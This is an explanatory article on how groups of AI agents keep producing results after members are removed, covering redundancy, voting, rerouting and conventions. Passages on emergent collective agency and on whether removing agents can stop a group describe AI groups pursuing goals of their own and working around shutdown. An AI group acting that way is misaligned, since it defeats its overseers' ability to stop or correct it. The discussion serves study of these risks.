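# Passive redundancy and adaptive rerouting: how groups of AI agents recover when members are removed

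## Why recovery after a removal has more than one explanation

Passive redundancy and adaptive rerouting are two ways a group of AI agents can keep producing a result after someone removes some of its members. Under passive redundancy, the group had more capacity than it needed from the start, and the surplus covers the loss. Under adaptive rerouting, the remaining agents respond to the loss by changing what they do, and they reach the same result in a way they had not used before. A group can also recover because its members follow fixed rules that happen to return it to its old state, as gravity returns a marble to the bottom of a bowl. Only adaptive rerouting is strong evidence that the group pursues the result, but an observer who knows only that the result survived cannot tell which mechanism caused the recovery.

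### Agents, groups and routes

A large language model (LLM) on its own takes in text and produces text. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in each turn of that loop the agent receives an observation, retrieves relevant information from its memory, reasons, plans, acts through a tool such as a search engine, and stores what happened for the next turn. Because each agent keeps its own memory, removing an agent can also remove information that no other member has.

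Agents pass work to one another mostly as messages and documents. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent makes a plan and starts several subagents that search in parallel. It then passes their findings to a citation agent, which matches claims to sources. In MetaGPT, a software-writing system that Qi and colleagues describe, agents acting as product manager, architect and engineer exchange requirement documents and design specifications. Agents can also coordinate without messages, by observing what the others do. Some designers fix every role before work starts, while others let agents choose or change roles as they go. If roles are fixed, losing an agent can leave a job that no other agent has instructions to do.

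*ResMAS* (2026), a paper on making groups of AI agents more resilient, represents a group as a graph in which each node is an agent with its own prompt and each arrow is a channel for messages. In this section, the *outcome* is the measured result that may persist or be lost, such as task success or a convention that the agents share. The *route* is the sequence of agents, actions and messages that produces the outcome. A *removal* takes an agent out of the running group. Replacing an agent, or cutting its messages while it keeps running, is a different intervention. *Recovery* means that the outcome stays at its earlier level after a removal, or returns to it.

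### Five agents and a missing checker

Suppose five agents produce short company reports for a news service. A coordinator assigns subjects, a researcher collects facts, and a writer turns them into a draft. A checker compares each claim in the draft with the sources and approves the draft or sends it back. A publisher posts the approved drafts. The outcome is the number of accurate reports published each hour. If the experimenter counted every published report, the group would seem to recover when the publisher had only stopped waiting for approval.

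Now the experimenter removes the checker, and after a while accurate reports appear as often as before. Perhaps the researcher had already been checking every draft against the sources, and the publisher had been instructed to accept approval from either agent. In that case, the group still has one of its two checkers, and it recovers without any agent doing anything new. This is passive redundancy, also called spare capacity.

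Perhaps, instead, each agent takes a task from the longest queue whenever it has free time. Without the checker, unread drafts pile up until checking has the longest queue, and the coordinator, which has the most idle time, starts to work through them. Before long the group spends about as much time on checking as it used to. This habit would even out the work after any disturbance, even if the tasks were worthless, because it doesn't depend on whether the reports are accurate.

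Alternatively, the group may have had no second reader and no such habit. Drafts sit unapproved, so the writer messages the other agents, and they agree on a check that isn't in anyone's instructions. The researcher works out the key figures again from the sources without seeing the draft, and the coordinator compares the two sets. If the figures match, the publisher posts the report. This is adaptive rerouting, because the agents reach the same outcome as before by a new route, which they adopted because the checker was gone.

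Real cases can mix these explanations. Four agents can do the work of five only if some of them have time to spare, so even the third explanation depends on a little spare time. It is still distinct, because spare time alone would not have got the drafts checked.

### The recovery curve

A recovery curve plots the outcome against time, from before the removal until the group has settled. It is also commonly called a *performance curve* or *resilience curve*. Its main features are the level before the removal, the drop, the time to return and the final level. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of disruptions on metro lines, sorts the usual measurements into magnitudes (the depth of the loss and the amount recovered), durations, rates of decline and recovery, and the area between the curve and the level before the disruption.

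Suppose the five agents publish ten accurate reports an hour for three hours. The experimenter then removes the checker, and the next four hourly counts are 4, 6, 8 and 10. Output drops by six reports an hour, recovers by the fourth hour, and ends at its original level. The area of the loss, meaning the total shortfall over those hours, is twelve reports.

Researchers often reduce the whole curve to one number. *ResMAS* defines resilience as a proportion of the area under the curve. Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, compare each disturbed run with an undisturbed baseline. They mark when the disruption began, when the damage was worst and when recovery ended, and they weight the decline and the recovery by how close the group stayed to the baseline. They write the weights as integrals, but the weights have to be averages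 if an undisturbed run is to score 1, as they intend. With averages, their score for a single measure is also a share of area. The five agents published 58 reports and an undisturbed group would have published 70, so they score about 0.83.

All three explanations can produce exactly these figures. If the researcher was a second checker, output dips because the publisher waits for the missing approval until a time limit runs out. If longer reports have longer limits, the short ones come through first and the count climbs back hour by hour. If the recovery came from the coordinator's habit of giving time to long queues, output is low until the backlog has drawn enough of that time. If the agents had to devise a new check, output is low while they devise it and get quicker at it. The depth and length of the dip depend on time limits, queue lengths and the speed of the agents, so an experimenter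 could tune any of the three groups to match the other two.

A flat curve is also ambiguous. It suggests spare capacity, since a second checker can cover a loss without delay. But LLM agents can exchange a dozen messages in a minute, so an hourly count could easily miss quick rerouting.

An experiment by Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues shows how easy it is to explain a score in a way that the score alone can't support. Groups of agents running on GPT-4 harvested apples in a simulated commons, where a tree dies once its last apple is gone. The experimenters disrupted the groups by adding a bot that harvested without restraint and by deleting apples at random at intervals, but they did not remove any agents. Groups that could not exchange messages scored much worse as the shocks grew, which the experimenters attribute to a lack of strategic adjustment. That may be right, but a group that kept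 trying new strategies and failing could get the same low score as one that never changed its behaviour. Groups that could send messages held up better, particularly at intermediate levels of disruption. This comparison is more informative than a single curve of scores because the experimenters changed how the agents could respond.

### Why a new route counts as evidence

William James described the relevant contrast in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never go round its edge. If a wall stands between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo climbs it or finds another way to reach her. The filings' path is fixed, so whether they reach the magnet depends on what is in the way. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely".

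A process that can only follow one path and a process that selects its actions for their result look alike while that path is open, because both reach the same end. When the path is blocked, the first should fail, whereas the second should try other paths. If the same end comes about after many different obstacles, by a different path each time, the end is the one constant in the behaviour. An observer who knows the end can predict what will happen at the next obstacle, which a list of the paths taken so far would not make possible.

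A return to an earlier state is weaker evidence of a goal. Lee and McShea's *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* recounts two examples from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Nagel does not count a ball in a bowl as goal directed, even though it keeps returning to the bottom. He does count a homing torpedo, because when the target ship moves, several parts of the torpedo respond together and turn the rudder to correct the course. Nagel's standard is looser than James's. A torpedo would presumably run into a sandbank in its path, as the filings run into the card, and Nagel would still call it goal directed. The five agents' queue habit falls somewhere between the two standards, since the agents respond to the backlog but always by the same rule. James's stricter test is safer for claims about a group's goals.

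A route that first appears after a removal may have been available all along. James reports an experiment in which acid is put on the right knee of a headless frog, and the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot is amputated, the frog often uses its left foot instead. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes argued that mere machinery would only have swung the stump, so the spinal cord must be acting for a purpose. James declined to say whether they had done justice to the premises. An obvious alternative is that a second reflex fires when the irritation persists, in which case the frog may have had the connection before the experimenters saw it used. Similarly, a check that an observer has never seen the five agents perform may be a fallback already written into their instructions.

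LLM agents add a difficulty that frogs do not, or not to the same degree, because their paths can vary even when nothing is removed. Anthropic reports that its agents may take completely different valid paths from identical starting points. For example, one agent may search three sources where another searches ten. A route that first appears after a removal might therefore have appeared anyway, and an experimenter needs to compare it with runs without a removal before attributing it to the removal.

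James offered his contrast as a test for mind. The argument about groups of agents uses it only to show that a group's behaviour is organised around the outcome, not that the group has experiences.

### What hangs on the explanation

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, describe the risk that several simple AI systems might unintentionally form a collective agent with capabilities and goals distinct from those of any member. They illustrate this with the actor-critic method, a standard design for systems that learn from reward. The actor chooses actions that the critic will rate highly, while the critic is trained only to predict the reward accurately. Neither component maximises the reward, yet the pair behaves as though it does. In the formal account they propose, a group counts as a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational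 and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which moderation bots on a social network, each programmed only to raise engagement or to filter out unwanted content, could together shift users' political views. The paper says its authors knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that fully automated corporations could develop motivations distinct from those of the agents inside them, by design or through market dynamics. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) comes closer to an observed case, describing agents on a shared message board whose conventions became binding and which issued prescriptions in the name of a collective interest. It does not claim that the board met all the criteria for corporate agency.

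Inspecting agents one at a time may not reveal a goal that belongs to the group but to no single member. Removing members and watching what the rest do is one of the few direct tests of the group, so it matters why the group recovers. The reason also matters to anyone who wants to stop a group or keep it running, because each explanation implies a different result from the next removal.

In the five-agent example, output returned to ten an hour after the checker was removed, and the effect of removing another agent depends on how the group recovered. If the researcher was the second checker, the group has used up its surplus, and removing the researcher too will end the supply of checked reports. If the queue habit restored output, other agents will keep filling gaps until too few are left, but an operator could stop the recovery by changing the habit, without removing anyone. If the agents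 devised a new check, they may devise another, so removing them one at a time could be a slow and unreliable way to stop them. The most prominent agent is also not necessarily the right one to remove. *The Hermon Moment* found that one agent on the message board was a major coordinator of the collective project but not its sovereign author. A project like that might well continue after its coordinator is removed.

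Built-in recovery can depend on a single mechanism. *MA-Mesh* (2026), a system for groups of LLM agents, includes a failover procedure based on the agents' roles. On web-development tasks under a combination of faults, the group reached 49.76% accuracy with the procedure and 4.13% without it. With no faults, the gap was small (59.68% against 52.50%). Nearly all of the resilience therefore depended on a procedure that the designers could switch off, though someone who saw only the 49.76% figure might have credited the agents' resourcefulness.

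The opposite mistake is to assume that a group is undamaged because its outcome did not change. In *Do we practice what we preach?*, a paper on power lines and other infrastructure, Halekotte, Mentges and Lichte (2024) point out that a storm can destroy a redundant line without reducing performance. Operators who see a flat performance curve may miss that the network has become more vulnerable to the next storm. They argue that one curve records how a system dealt with one event. In their view, the system's wider capacities cannot be observed directly, and inferring them from performance data requires curves from several different disruptions.

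## How spare capacity covers a loss

Spare capacity is the simplest explanation of a recovery because it does not require the remaining agents to notice the removal. The number of losses it can cover depends on how the group combines its members' work. Some groups run copies in parallel and need only one to succeed, some take a vote, and some keep an agent in reserve. For copies and votes, short formulas predict how much each removal will reduce performance.

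### Copies, votes and standbys

Suppose several agents attempt the same programming problem separately, and an automatic test picks out any program that works. One success is enough. Let each agent succeed with probability p, and let the agents fail independently, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. All n agents then fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the group succeeds with probability

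1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each agent independently solves a problem with probability p = 0.6, the probability that at least one of five agents solves it is 0.990. This falls to 0.974 with four agents and 0.84 with two. In a trial of a hundred problems, removing the first agent would lead to one or two fewer successes, which an experimenter could easily put down to chance.

Often no such test exists, and the group has to settle on an answer without knowing which one is right. A majority vote is the usual solution. When an odd number n of agents vote on a yes-or-no question, the probability that more than half of them are right is

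Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of n. With p = 0.7, five agents can win by three, four or five correct votes. Those cases have probabilities of 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to 0.837. Three agents give 0.784.

Removing one of five voters leaves four, and four can tie. Suppose each agent is right with probability 0.7. If a coin flip breaks ties, the group of four is right with probability 0.784, the same as a group of three. If the rule still requires three correct votes, that probability falls to 0.652, which is worse than one agent working alone. Voting helps only when agents are right more often than not. If each agent is right with probability 0.4, five voters are right with probability 0.317 and three with probability 0.352, so removing two members improves the result.

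A standby stays idle until a fixed rule activates it. Typically, the working agent sends a regular signal to a monitor, which transfers the work to the standby if no signal arrives within a set time. The role-based failover in *MA-Mesh* is of this general type. After the working agent is removed, the group's success rate is the standby's success rate multiplied by the chance that the monitor detects the loss. If those are 0.6 and 0.9, the group's success rate is 0.54.

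A standby follows a rule the designer chose in advance, although its starting new work can look like adaptation. The rule doesn't depend on the outcome, so the standby would start even if someone cut the monitor's signal while the original agent was working perfectly well.

### When copies fail together

Copies of one language model are unlikely to fail independently. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a group of five copies succeeds if at least one copy is right. If every attempt at every question has an independent 60% chance of success, the group succeeds with probability 0.990. If instead the model always gets the same 60% of questions right and the rest wrong, the group's success rate stays at 0.6 however many copies are added. Real models presumably fall between these extremes.

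Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, use a method from safety engineering to handle cases between fully independent and fully shared failures. They assume that some fraction of the strongest agent's failures has a cause that makes every agent fail at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. Suppose five copies each fail 40% of the time, and half of that risk is shared. The shared cause makes the whole group fail 20% of the time. In the other 80%, each agent fails with probability (0.4 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25, and all five fail together only about once in a thousand times. The group therefore succeeds with probability 0.799, compared with 0.990 if all failures were independent.

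The table gives the probability of success as the group shrinks.

| Agents left | One success is enough, p = 0.6, independent | One success is enough, p = 0.6, half the risk shared | Majority, p = 0.7, coin decides ties | Majority, p = 0.7, ties count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.990 | 0.799 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| 4 | 0.974 | 0.797 | 0.784 | 0.652 |
| 3 | 0.936 | 0.788 | 0.784 | 0.784 |
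| 2 | 0.840 | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.490 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

Shared failures lower the group's score, but they also make removals look harmless. Going from five agents to two lowers the score by 0.15 when failures are independent, but by only 0.05 when half the risk is shared. If all the risk were shared, the score would not change until the last agent was removed. A group whose score barely changes as members leave may have excellent backup, or it may have had members that never added anything.

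Using different models should reduce the shared part without eliminating it. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that agents on different models often still share a prompt template, a source of evidence and much of their training data. If an earlier agent gives all the copies the same wrong document, adding more copies at the end will not correct the error.

### A vote that lost a member

The same researchers tested a vote on a working pipeline that looks up a chemical on the European Chemicals Agency's website and returns its official hazard statements. They ran three versions of the agent that reads the page, one each on GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that teams can host themselves. The vote kept each hazard statement that a majority of the available agents reported. In ten runs on each of nine substances, GPT-5-mini made no mistakes, Gemini failed 7 times and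 Qwen failed 30 times. The vote masked 36 of those 37 failures.

The exception happened when a server error made the group's Gemini call fail. The rule required the two remaining agents to agree, so when Qwen omitted a statement for acetone, the vote dropped it, although GPT-5-mini had reported it correctly. Server errors took Gemini out of three of the 90 votes. The group got one of those three wrong and none of the other 87. Three votes are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the cause of this error is clear. With only two agents left, GPT-5-mini could not outvote Qwen's omission, so losing one of three voters removed the group's protection against such a mistake.

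It also mattered which agent was missing. GPT-5-mini alone did at least as well as the vote, and the researchers conclude that voting guarded against the weakest model without clearly beating the best. Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same run. Without GPT-5-mini, both would have had to agree, so the group would have failed whenever either of them did, which was in 37 of the 70 runs on substances with more than one hazard statement.

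The absence of joint failures is only weak evidence that different models fail independently, or even that they cover for each other. Gemini's failures all came from one of the seven substances and Qwen's from three. The researchers calculate that, by chance alone, there would be no overlap between them four times in seven.

The combining rule can fail as well. If it fails with probability v, and the probability that too many agents fail is f, the group fails with probability v + (1 − v)f. Adding agents cannot bring this below v. The researchers estimate that if the voting step failed on 5% of demands, the group would lose most of its advantage over the middle model, Gemini. Experiments that remove only agents don't measure how much of the group's resilience depends on this step.

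### Overlap between different parts

Different parts can also cover for one another if their abilities overlap. Biologists call this degeneracy, which Edelman and Gally define as "the ability of elements that are structurally different to perform the same function" (quoted in Rathour and Narayanan, 2019, *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity*). Redundancy in the strict sense means identical parts. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, illustrates redundancy with a boat that has two engines and degeneracy with a boat that has sails and oars. Contaminated fuel could stop both engines, but the crew of the second boat could still row. Degeneracy can therefore protect against some of the failures that would disable all the identical parts at once.

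*Degeneracy* (Whitacre, 2010) emphasises that degenerate parts overlap only partly, so they can replace each other under some conditions but do different things under others. Cells, for example, can break down glucose by two chemical pathways that substitute for each other if necessary, although their total effects on metabolism differ. A group of agents that covers a loss in this way may keep its main outcome but change in other ways, such as cost or style.

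Whitacre also describes a model in which each agent can do two kinds of task but only one at a time. Suppose some agents can search or write, others can write or check, and others can check or publish. If the group loses a publisher and has a spare searcher, the searcher can't publish, but a checker can move to publishing, a writer to checking and the spare searcher to writing. If the agents in each job were identical copies that could do only that job, the spare searcher couldn't help cover the loss.

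Such a shift can be passive or adaptive, depending on what triggers it. In this model it is passive, because every agent takes on whatever tasks match its fixed abilities and the group only has to keep following that rule. Agents with the same overlapping abilities could also work out the exchange themselves after the loss, which would be adaptive rerouting. Both mechanisms can use degeneracy because it describes what the agents can do, not how tasks are reassigned.

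Neuroscientists have found that removing a component is an unreliable test for degeneracy. A degenerate system need not compensate for every loss, so Rathour and Narayanan call it a common misconception that a gene must be essential, and degeneracy absent, if deleting the gene impairs an animal's behaviour. An animal adapts to the missing gene in many ways at once, and those adaptations may not restore the one behaviour that the researchers measured. They may even cause the deficit. Animals also differ in their internal make-up, so the same deletion can matter in one and not in another.

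Agents can fail to cover for a removed member even when one of them could do its work. If reports stop when the checker is removed, another agent may have been able to check them but was busy or had received no message that the checker was gone. A failed recovery shows that the group did not use an alternative on that occasion, but it does not prove that the group had none.

### Roles that exist only in the prompt

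In many groups of LLM agents, every member runs on the same model, and only the prompts distinguish the accountant from the lawyer. Each agent may therefore be able to do every job in the group, whereas a human team that loses its only accountant has probably lost most of its knowledge of accounting.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MeshHeal*, a paper mainly about a system for routing work away from failing agents. They gave five models questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and used prompts to assign each agent some abilities. In one condition they did not mention the agent's competence at the other abilities, and in the second they told the agent it was unreliable at them. If prompts could create specialists, the second condition should have lowered accuracy on the unassigned abilities without affecting accuracy on the assigned ones.

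The prompt did little to turn the models into specialists. The gap between assigned and unassigned abilities widened by 0.015 to 0.058. GPT-OSS-120B, told that it was unreliable, still answered 83.1% of the questions outside its role correctly, against 83.3% of those within it. When the prompt didn't mention competence, three of the five models did slightly better outside their roles than inside them. Qwen-2.5-7B was the only model whose accuracy outside its role collapsed, from 49.4% to 21.9%, but its accuracy within the role also fell, from 55.8% to 34.2%, so the prompt had made it worse at nearly everything without making it a specialist.

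The sample was small, with five questions per task type under each of four sets of assignments, and benchmark questions are simpler than most work agents do. Still, removing "the mathematician" from a group like this probably does not remove the group's ability to do mathematics. Other agents may already have been doing the calculations, since an agent prompted to be the writer may still solve the whole problem first. Removing the mathematician would then not affect the group's results, and the group would look more adaptable than it is.

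Chen and colleagues propose that agents with different roles should have real differences in ability. In their evaluations, an agent uses a strong model for the abilities it holds and a very weak one for everything else. A task that reaches the wrong agent will then usually fail, so the mistake shows up in the final score. Designers can also create real specialists by giving only one agent a certain tool, password or set of records.

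If another agent takes over the missing agent's work, knowing that it already had the ability is not enough to determine how the group recovered. The agent may have started using that ability only after the loss, and because of it. An experimenter has to find out what the agents were doing before the removal as well as what they could have done.

### Groups with members to spare

Some of the best evidence that groups carry surplus members comes from research on making groups cheaper to run. *AgentDropout* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for agents that a group can do without in each round of a discussion. It treats each round as a network and gives every message channel between agents a weight, starting at 0.5. It then runs versions of the network on a few dozen training problems and increases the weights that go with good scores. The method removes the agents with the lowest total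 weight from each round and thins out the remaining channels in a similar way.

The smaller groups did better on average across six benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The average score rose from 65.7 to 68.7 for groups running on Llama 3 8B and from 92.7 to 93.7 for groups running on the much larger DeepSeek-V3, so some members had evidently been making the results worse in some rounds. The smaller groups also used about a fifth fewer tokens, the units of text that models process, than groups trimmed by earlier methods.

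This does not mean that any member was expendable. Wang and colleagues removed the agents that contributed least and then adjusted the channels among those that remained, whereas an agent removed at random might have been an important one. One model answering alone with a plain prompt averaged 64.2 on Llama and 91.1 on DeepSeek, so the full groups had gained only about 1.6 points by working together. On benchmarks like these, removing all but one competent agent would hardly change the score, so tasks that one agent can do alone are a poor test of whether a group recovers.

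Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taming "Zombie" Agents*, object to removing agents permanently. An agent may be unhelpful in one round because it has made something up or lacks a piece of knowledge, then become useful again when the discussion moves on. Their system classifies each agent as active, on standby or terminated. An agent on standby produces no new answers, but a summary of its last one keeps circulating, and a trained policy can bring the agent back. The researchers report scores 2.33% higher than those of strong competing methods, with 15% fewer tokens.

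Both papers find surplus members, but they differ on whether the surplus is permanent. If Zhang and colleagues are right, a removal that has no effect today can still harm the group later, when it needs the missing agent. Their method may have a related weakness. In training, they penalise active agents whose messages differ from the average, on the theory that outliers are probably hallucinating. That could also sideline an agent that the group can spare while the majority is right but needs when that agent alone is right.

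### What redundancy means in an intact group

It would be convenient to measure spare capacity from records of a group at work, without removing anyone. Partial information decomposition looks like a way to do this. It starts with two sources, such as the behaviour of two agents, and a target, such as the group's next result. Mutual information, written I, measures how much the sources reduce uncertainty about the target, and the method divides it into four parts:

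I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

Redundant information is available from either source alone, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. For example, information about whether two coin tosses match is synergistic, because seeing one coin reveals nothing about whether they match. The data give only three equations for the four parts (redundancy, synergy and the unique information from each source), so a researcher must also define one part, usually redundancy, and the result can depend on that definition.

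*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied the method to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a number game. Each agent proposes a number without seeing the others' proposals, and the group wins when the sum equals a hidden target. After each round the agents learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. Two hundred groups received plain instructions. In another two hundred, each agent was given a persona, and in a third set the agents were given personas and also told to think about what the others might do. Riedl found synergy under all three sets of instructions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better.

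The number game provides no evidence that redundancy protects a group against losing an agent, because Riedl tested the measures by shuffling the records and changing the prompts, and never removed an agent. Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue more generally, in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, that redundant information makes a system robust because several parts carry it, while synergy is fragile because the failure of one part can destroy it. They cite experiments on attention heads, which are components inside a language model, in which disabling the most synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones did.

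The number game shows why the inference can fail. If ten agents always make identical proposals, anyone who knows one proposal knows them all, so the information is entirely redundant. But removing one agent immediately reduces the sum by a tenth, because none of the other nine supplies its share of the total.

The opposite error is just as possible, because someone who equates synergy with fragility would predict a collapse even where the group can recover. Two agents may have settled into complementary proposals, so that only the pair together predicts the result. If one is removed, the other learns that the sum is too low and raises its number until the total is right.

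In both cases the measurement describes how the agents behave while everyone is present, and a removal can change what information the remaining agents receive and how they respond. Riedl and Rosas distinguish detecting synergy from identifying causes and making predictions, which are harder. Decomposition can suggest which agents would be interesting to remove, but researchers still have to remove them to see the effect.

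### The signature of spare capacity

Copies or voters that cover a loss are already working when it happens, so the outcome should dip slightly or not at all. A standby adds a pause of about the monitor's time limit plus its own start-up time. In either case, the remaining agents should show no new behaviour, and their messages and actions should resemble those in runs without a removal, except that a standby starts work as its rule prescribes.

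The number of copies also limits how many losses the group can cover, however much time passes between removals. An experimenter who measures how often one agent succeeds and how often copies fail together can calculate the expected score at each group size in advance. If the group keeps scoring well above that figure after its copies run out, something other than spare capacity is maintaining its score.

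## How a group returns to the same state without seeking it

A group can keep recovering after its spare copies have run out without its members doing anything new. A fixed rule, such as the news agents' habit of working on the longest queue, may return the group to the same state after a disturbance.

### A marble in a bowl

A marble pushed up the side of a bowl and released rolls back, overshoots a few times and settles at the bottom. The bottom is an *attractor*, a state that a system returns to under unchanged rules from any starting point in a surrounding region. That region is the *basin*, which for the marble is the inside of the bowl up to the rim. If the marble is pushed past the rim, the same gravity pulls it to the floor instead.

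The *return rate* is the share of the remaining distance that the system closes per unit of time. If it closes a share r per round, a displacement d shrinks to d(1 − r)^t after t rounds. With r = 0.5, a displacement of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. In many systems r varies with the size of the displacement. The number of earlier pushes does not affect r, because those pushes leave the marble unchanged.

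Removing an agent can disturb a group's current state, and it can also change the dynamics that return the group to its earlier state. If the remaining agents can go on applying the same rule, the removal at most disturbs the current state. If the rule needed the missing agent, the removal has changed the dynamics, and the old attractor, the state the group used to settle into, may no longer exist.

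### A hundred agents and a majority rule

Suppose 100 agents each use one of two names for the same thing, A or B. In every round, each agent looks at three others at random and adopts the name that most of them use. If x is the share of agents using A, all three use A with probability x³, and exactly two of them do with probability 3x²(1 − x). The expected share using A in the next round is the sum of these:

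3x² − 2x³.

If the share of agents using one of the two names is 0, 0.5 or 1, it stays the same in the next round. Full agreement on either name is an attractor, meaning the group returns to it after a small disturbance. An even split is not an attractor, because a small lead for one name grows by about half each round.

Suppose all 100 agents use A, and an experimenter replaces 40 of them with newcomers who use B but follow the same rule. The share using A drops to 0.60, then rises to 0.648, then to about 0.716, and eventually to 1. If the experimenter replaces 60 agents instead, the share drops to 0.40, then to 0.352, and the group settles on B. The table gives the expected shares for several sizes of disturbance.

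| Newcomers using B | Share using A at first | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | Rounds until 99% agree | Final name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.972 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 2 | A |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.896 | 0.970 | 0.997 | 3 | A |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.803 | 6 | A |
| 49 | 0.51 | 0.515 | 0.522 | 0.534 | 12 | A |
| 60 | 0.40 | 0.352 | 0.284 | 0.197 | 6 | B |

In a real group of 100, chance can affect the outcome near the edge of the basin. With 45 newcomers, A should recover, but in about one run in twenty the random samples will give B a majority after the first round.

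All of these disturbances replace agents with newcomers. If the experimenter removes 60 of the 100 agents without replacing them, the remaining 40 all use A, so the share stays at 1 and the convention survives without any recovery. A removal changes the share only when the group is already divided. For example, if 60 agents use A and 40 use B, removing 30 of the A users leaves A with 43% of the group, and B takes over.

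Whether the group recovers also depends on what the experimenter measures. Replacing 60 agents with newcomers ends the group's use of A, but the group returns to agreement on some name in six rounds, just as it does when the experimenter replaces 40.

Newcomers who never change their minds are much more powerful. Suppose a share c of the agents uses B whatever the others do. The expected share using A in the next round is then

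(1 − c)(3x² − 2x³).

A can persist only if the share of stubborn agents, c, is no more than 1/9, or about 11%. In a group of 100 with 10 stubborn agents, the number using A settles at about 83. With 12, A keeps losing users until B has taken over. Twelve stubborn agents can therefore switch the group to B even though 49 ordinary newcomers cannot, because the stubborn agents keep using B in every round.

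### A ring of machines that repairs itself

Engineers sometimes build attractors on purpose. In *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control* (1974), Edsger Dijkstra considered machines that must take turns without a central controller. He called a state legitimate if it met the designer's requirement, in this case that exactly one machine has the turn. He looked for fixed rules that would lead the machines from any state to a legitimate one and then keep them in legitimate states.

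In one of his solutions, the machines form a ring, and each stores a number and can read the number of the machine before it. An ordinary machine has the turn when the two numbers differ, and it then copies its predecessor's number. One special machine has the turn when the two numbers are equal, and it then adds one to its own, going back to 0 after the largest number allowed.

Suppose a ring of four machines uses the numbers 0 to 4, and a fault leaves them holding 2, 0, 3 and 1, with the special machine first. Each of the three ordinary machines holds a different number from its predecessor, so all three have the turn at once. If the second machine acts, the numbers become 2, 2, 3, 1. If the third then acts, they become 2, 2, 2, 1, and only the fourth machine still has the turn. From then on, a single turn travels round the ring. The machines repaired the ring without detecting a fault,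 by following the same rule they use in normal operation.

This guarantee covers changes to the numbers, but not the removal of machines. If someone takes out an ordinary machine and connects its neighbours, the smaller ring still repairs itself. If someone takes out the special machine, only copiers remain, and a copier has the turn only when its number differs from that of the neighbour it copies. The numbers can't change at exactly one place around a closed ring, because they have to return to the starting value. The ring can therefore never again have exactly one machine with the turn.

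### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested something close to the majority example on LLM agents. Most of their groups had 24 members, all running on the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions, and the prompt described a game between two players without mentioning a larger group. With three of the four models, the group had settled on one name by about the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

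The agents behaved much as if they followed a fixed rule. For any given memory, a model's probability of choosing each name stayed the same throughout. In tests of Llama-3.1-70B with two names, an agent repeated its name 99.4% of the time after a first match and switched 97.3% of the time after a first mismatch. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) therefore replaces the live models with tables of their probabilities for every possible memory, which makes games of up to 100,000 rounds practical. A group that runs on these tables can't develop new behavior, so any recovery must come from the unchanged rule.

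All 40 groups of agents running on Llama-3.1-70B settled on the name M rather than Q, although the model had shown no significant preference with an empty memory. When an agent had played M against a partner's Q and then Q against a partner's M, it chose M next with probability 0.848. With the names swapped, it chose Q with probability only 0.451. These small differences accumulated until the whole group used M. Much simpler agents can produce the same drift. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes a model in which agents store names and, if they hold both, pick one with a fixed probability. When Flint Ashery and colleagues simulated biased agents of this kind, even a small bias led the whole group to the favoured name.

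The researchers tested how firmly a group held its convention by filling every agent's memory with one name and then adding committed agents who always used the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn the convention.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
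| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama-3.1 groups abandoned Q even with no committed agents present. Full agreement on Q was an unstable state for them, not an attractor.

These thresholds measure resistance to steady pressure, as with the stubborn agents above, and a group might absorb a much larger one-off disturbance. They also come from only ten runs per experiment, or three for Llama-3. For the other models, a takeover counted only if it happened within 30 rounds.

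A group's stability when undisturbed was a poor guide to its resilience. Llama-3.1 groups strayed slightly from agreement on M on their own but kept returning to it. Llama-3 groups did not, yet a single committed agent disturbed them far more. Flint Ashery and colleagues propose describing a basin by its width (the range of starting points that lead to the convention) and its pull, which includes the speed of return.

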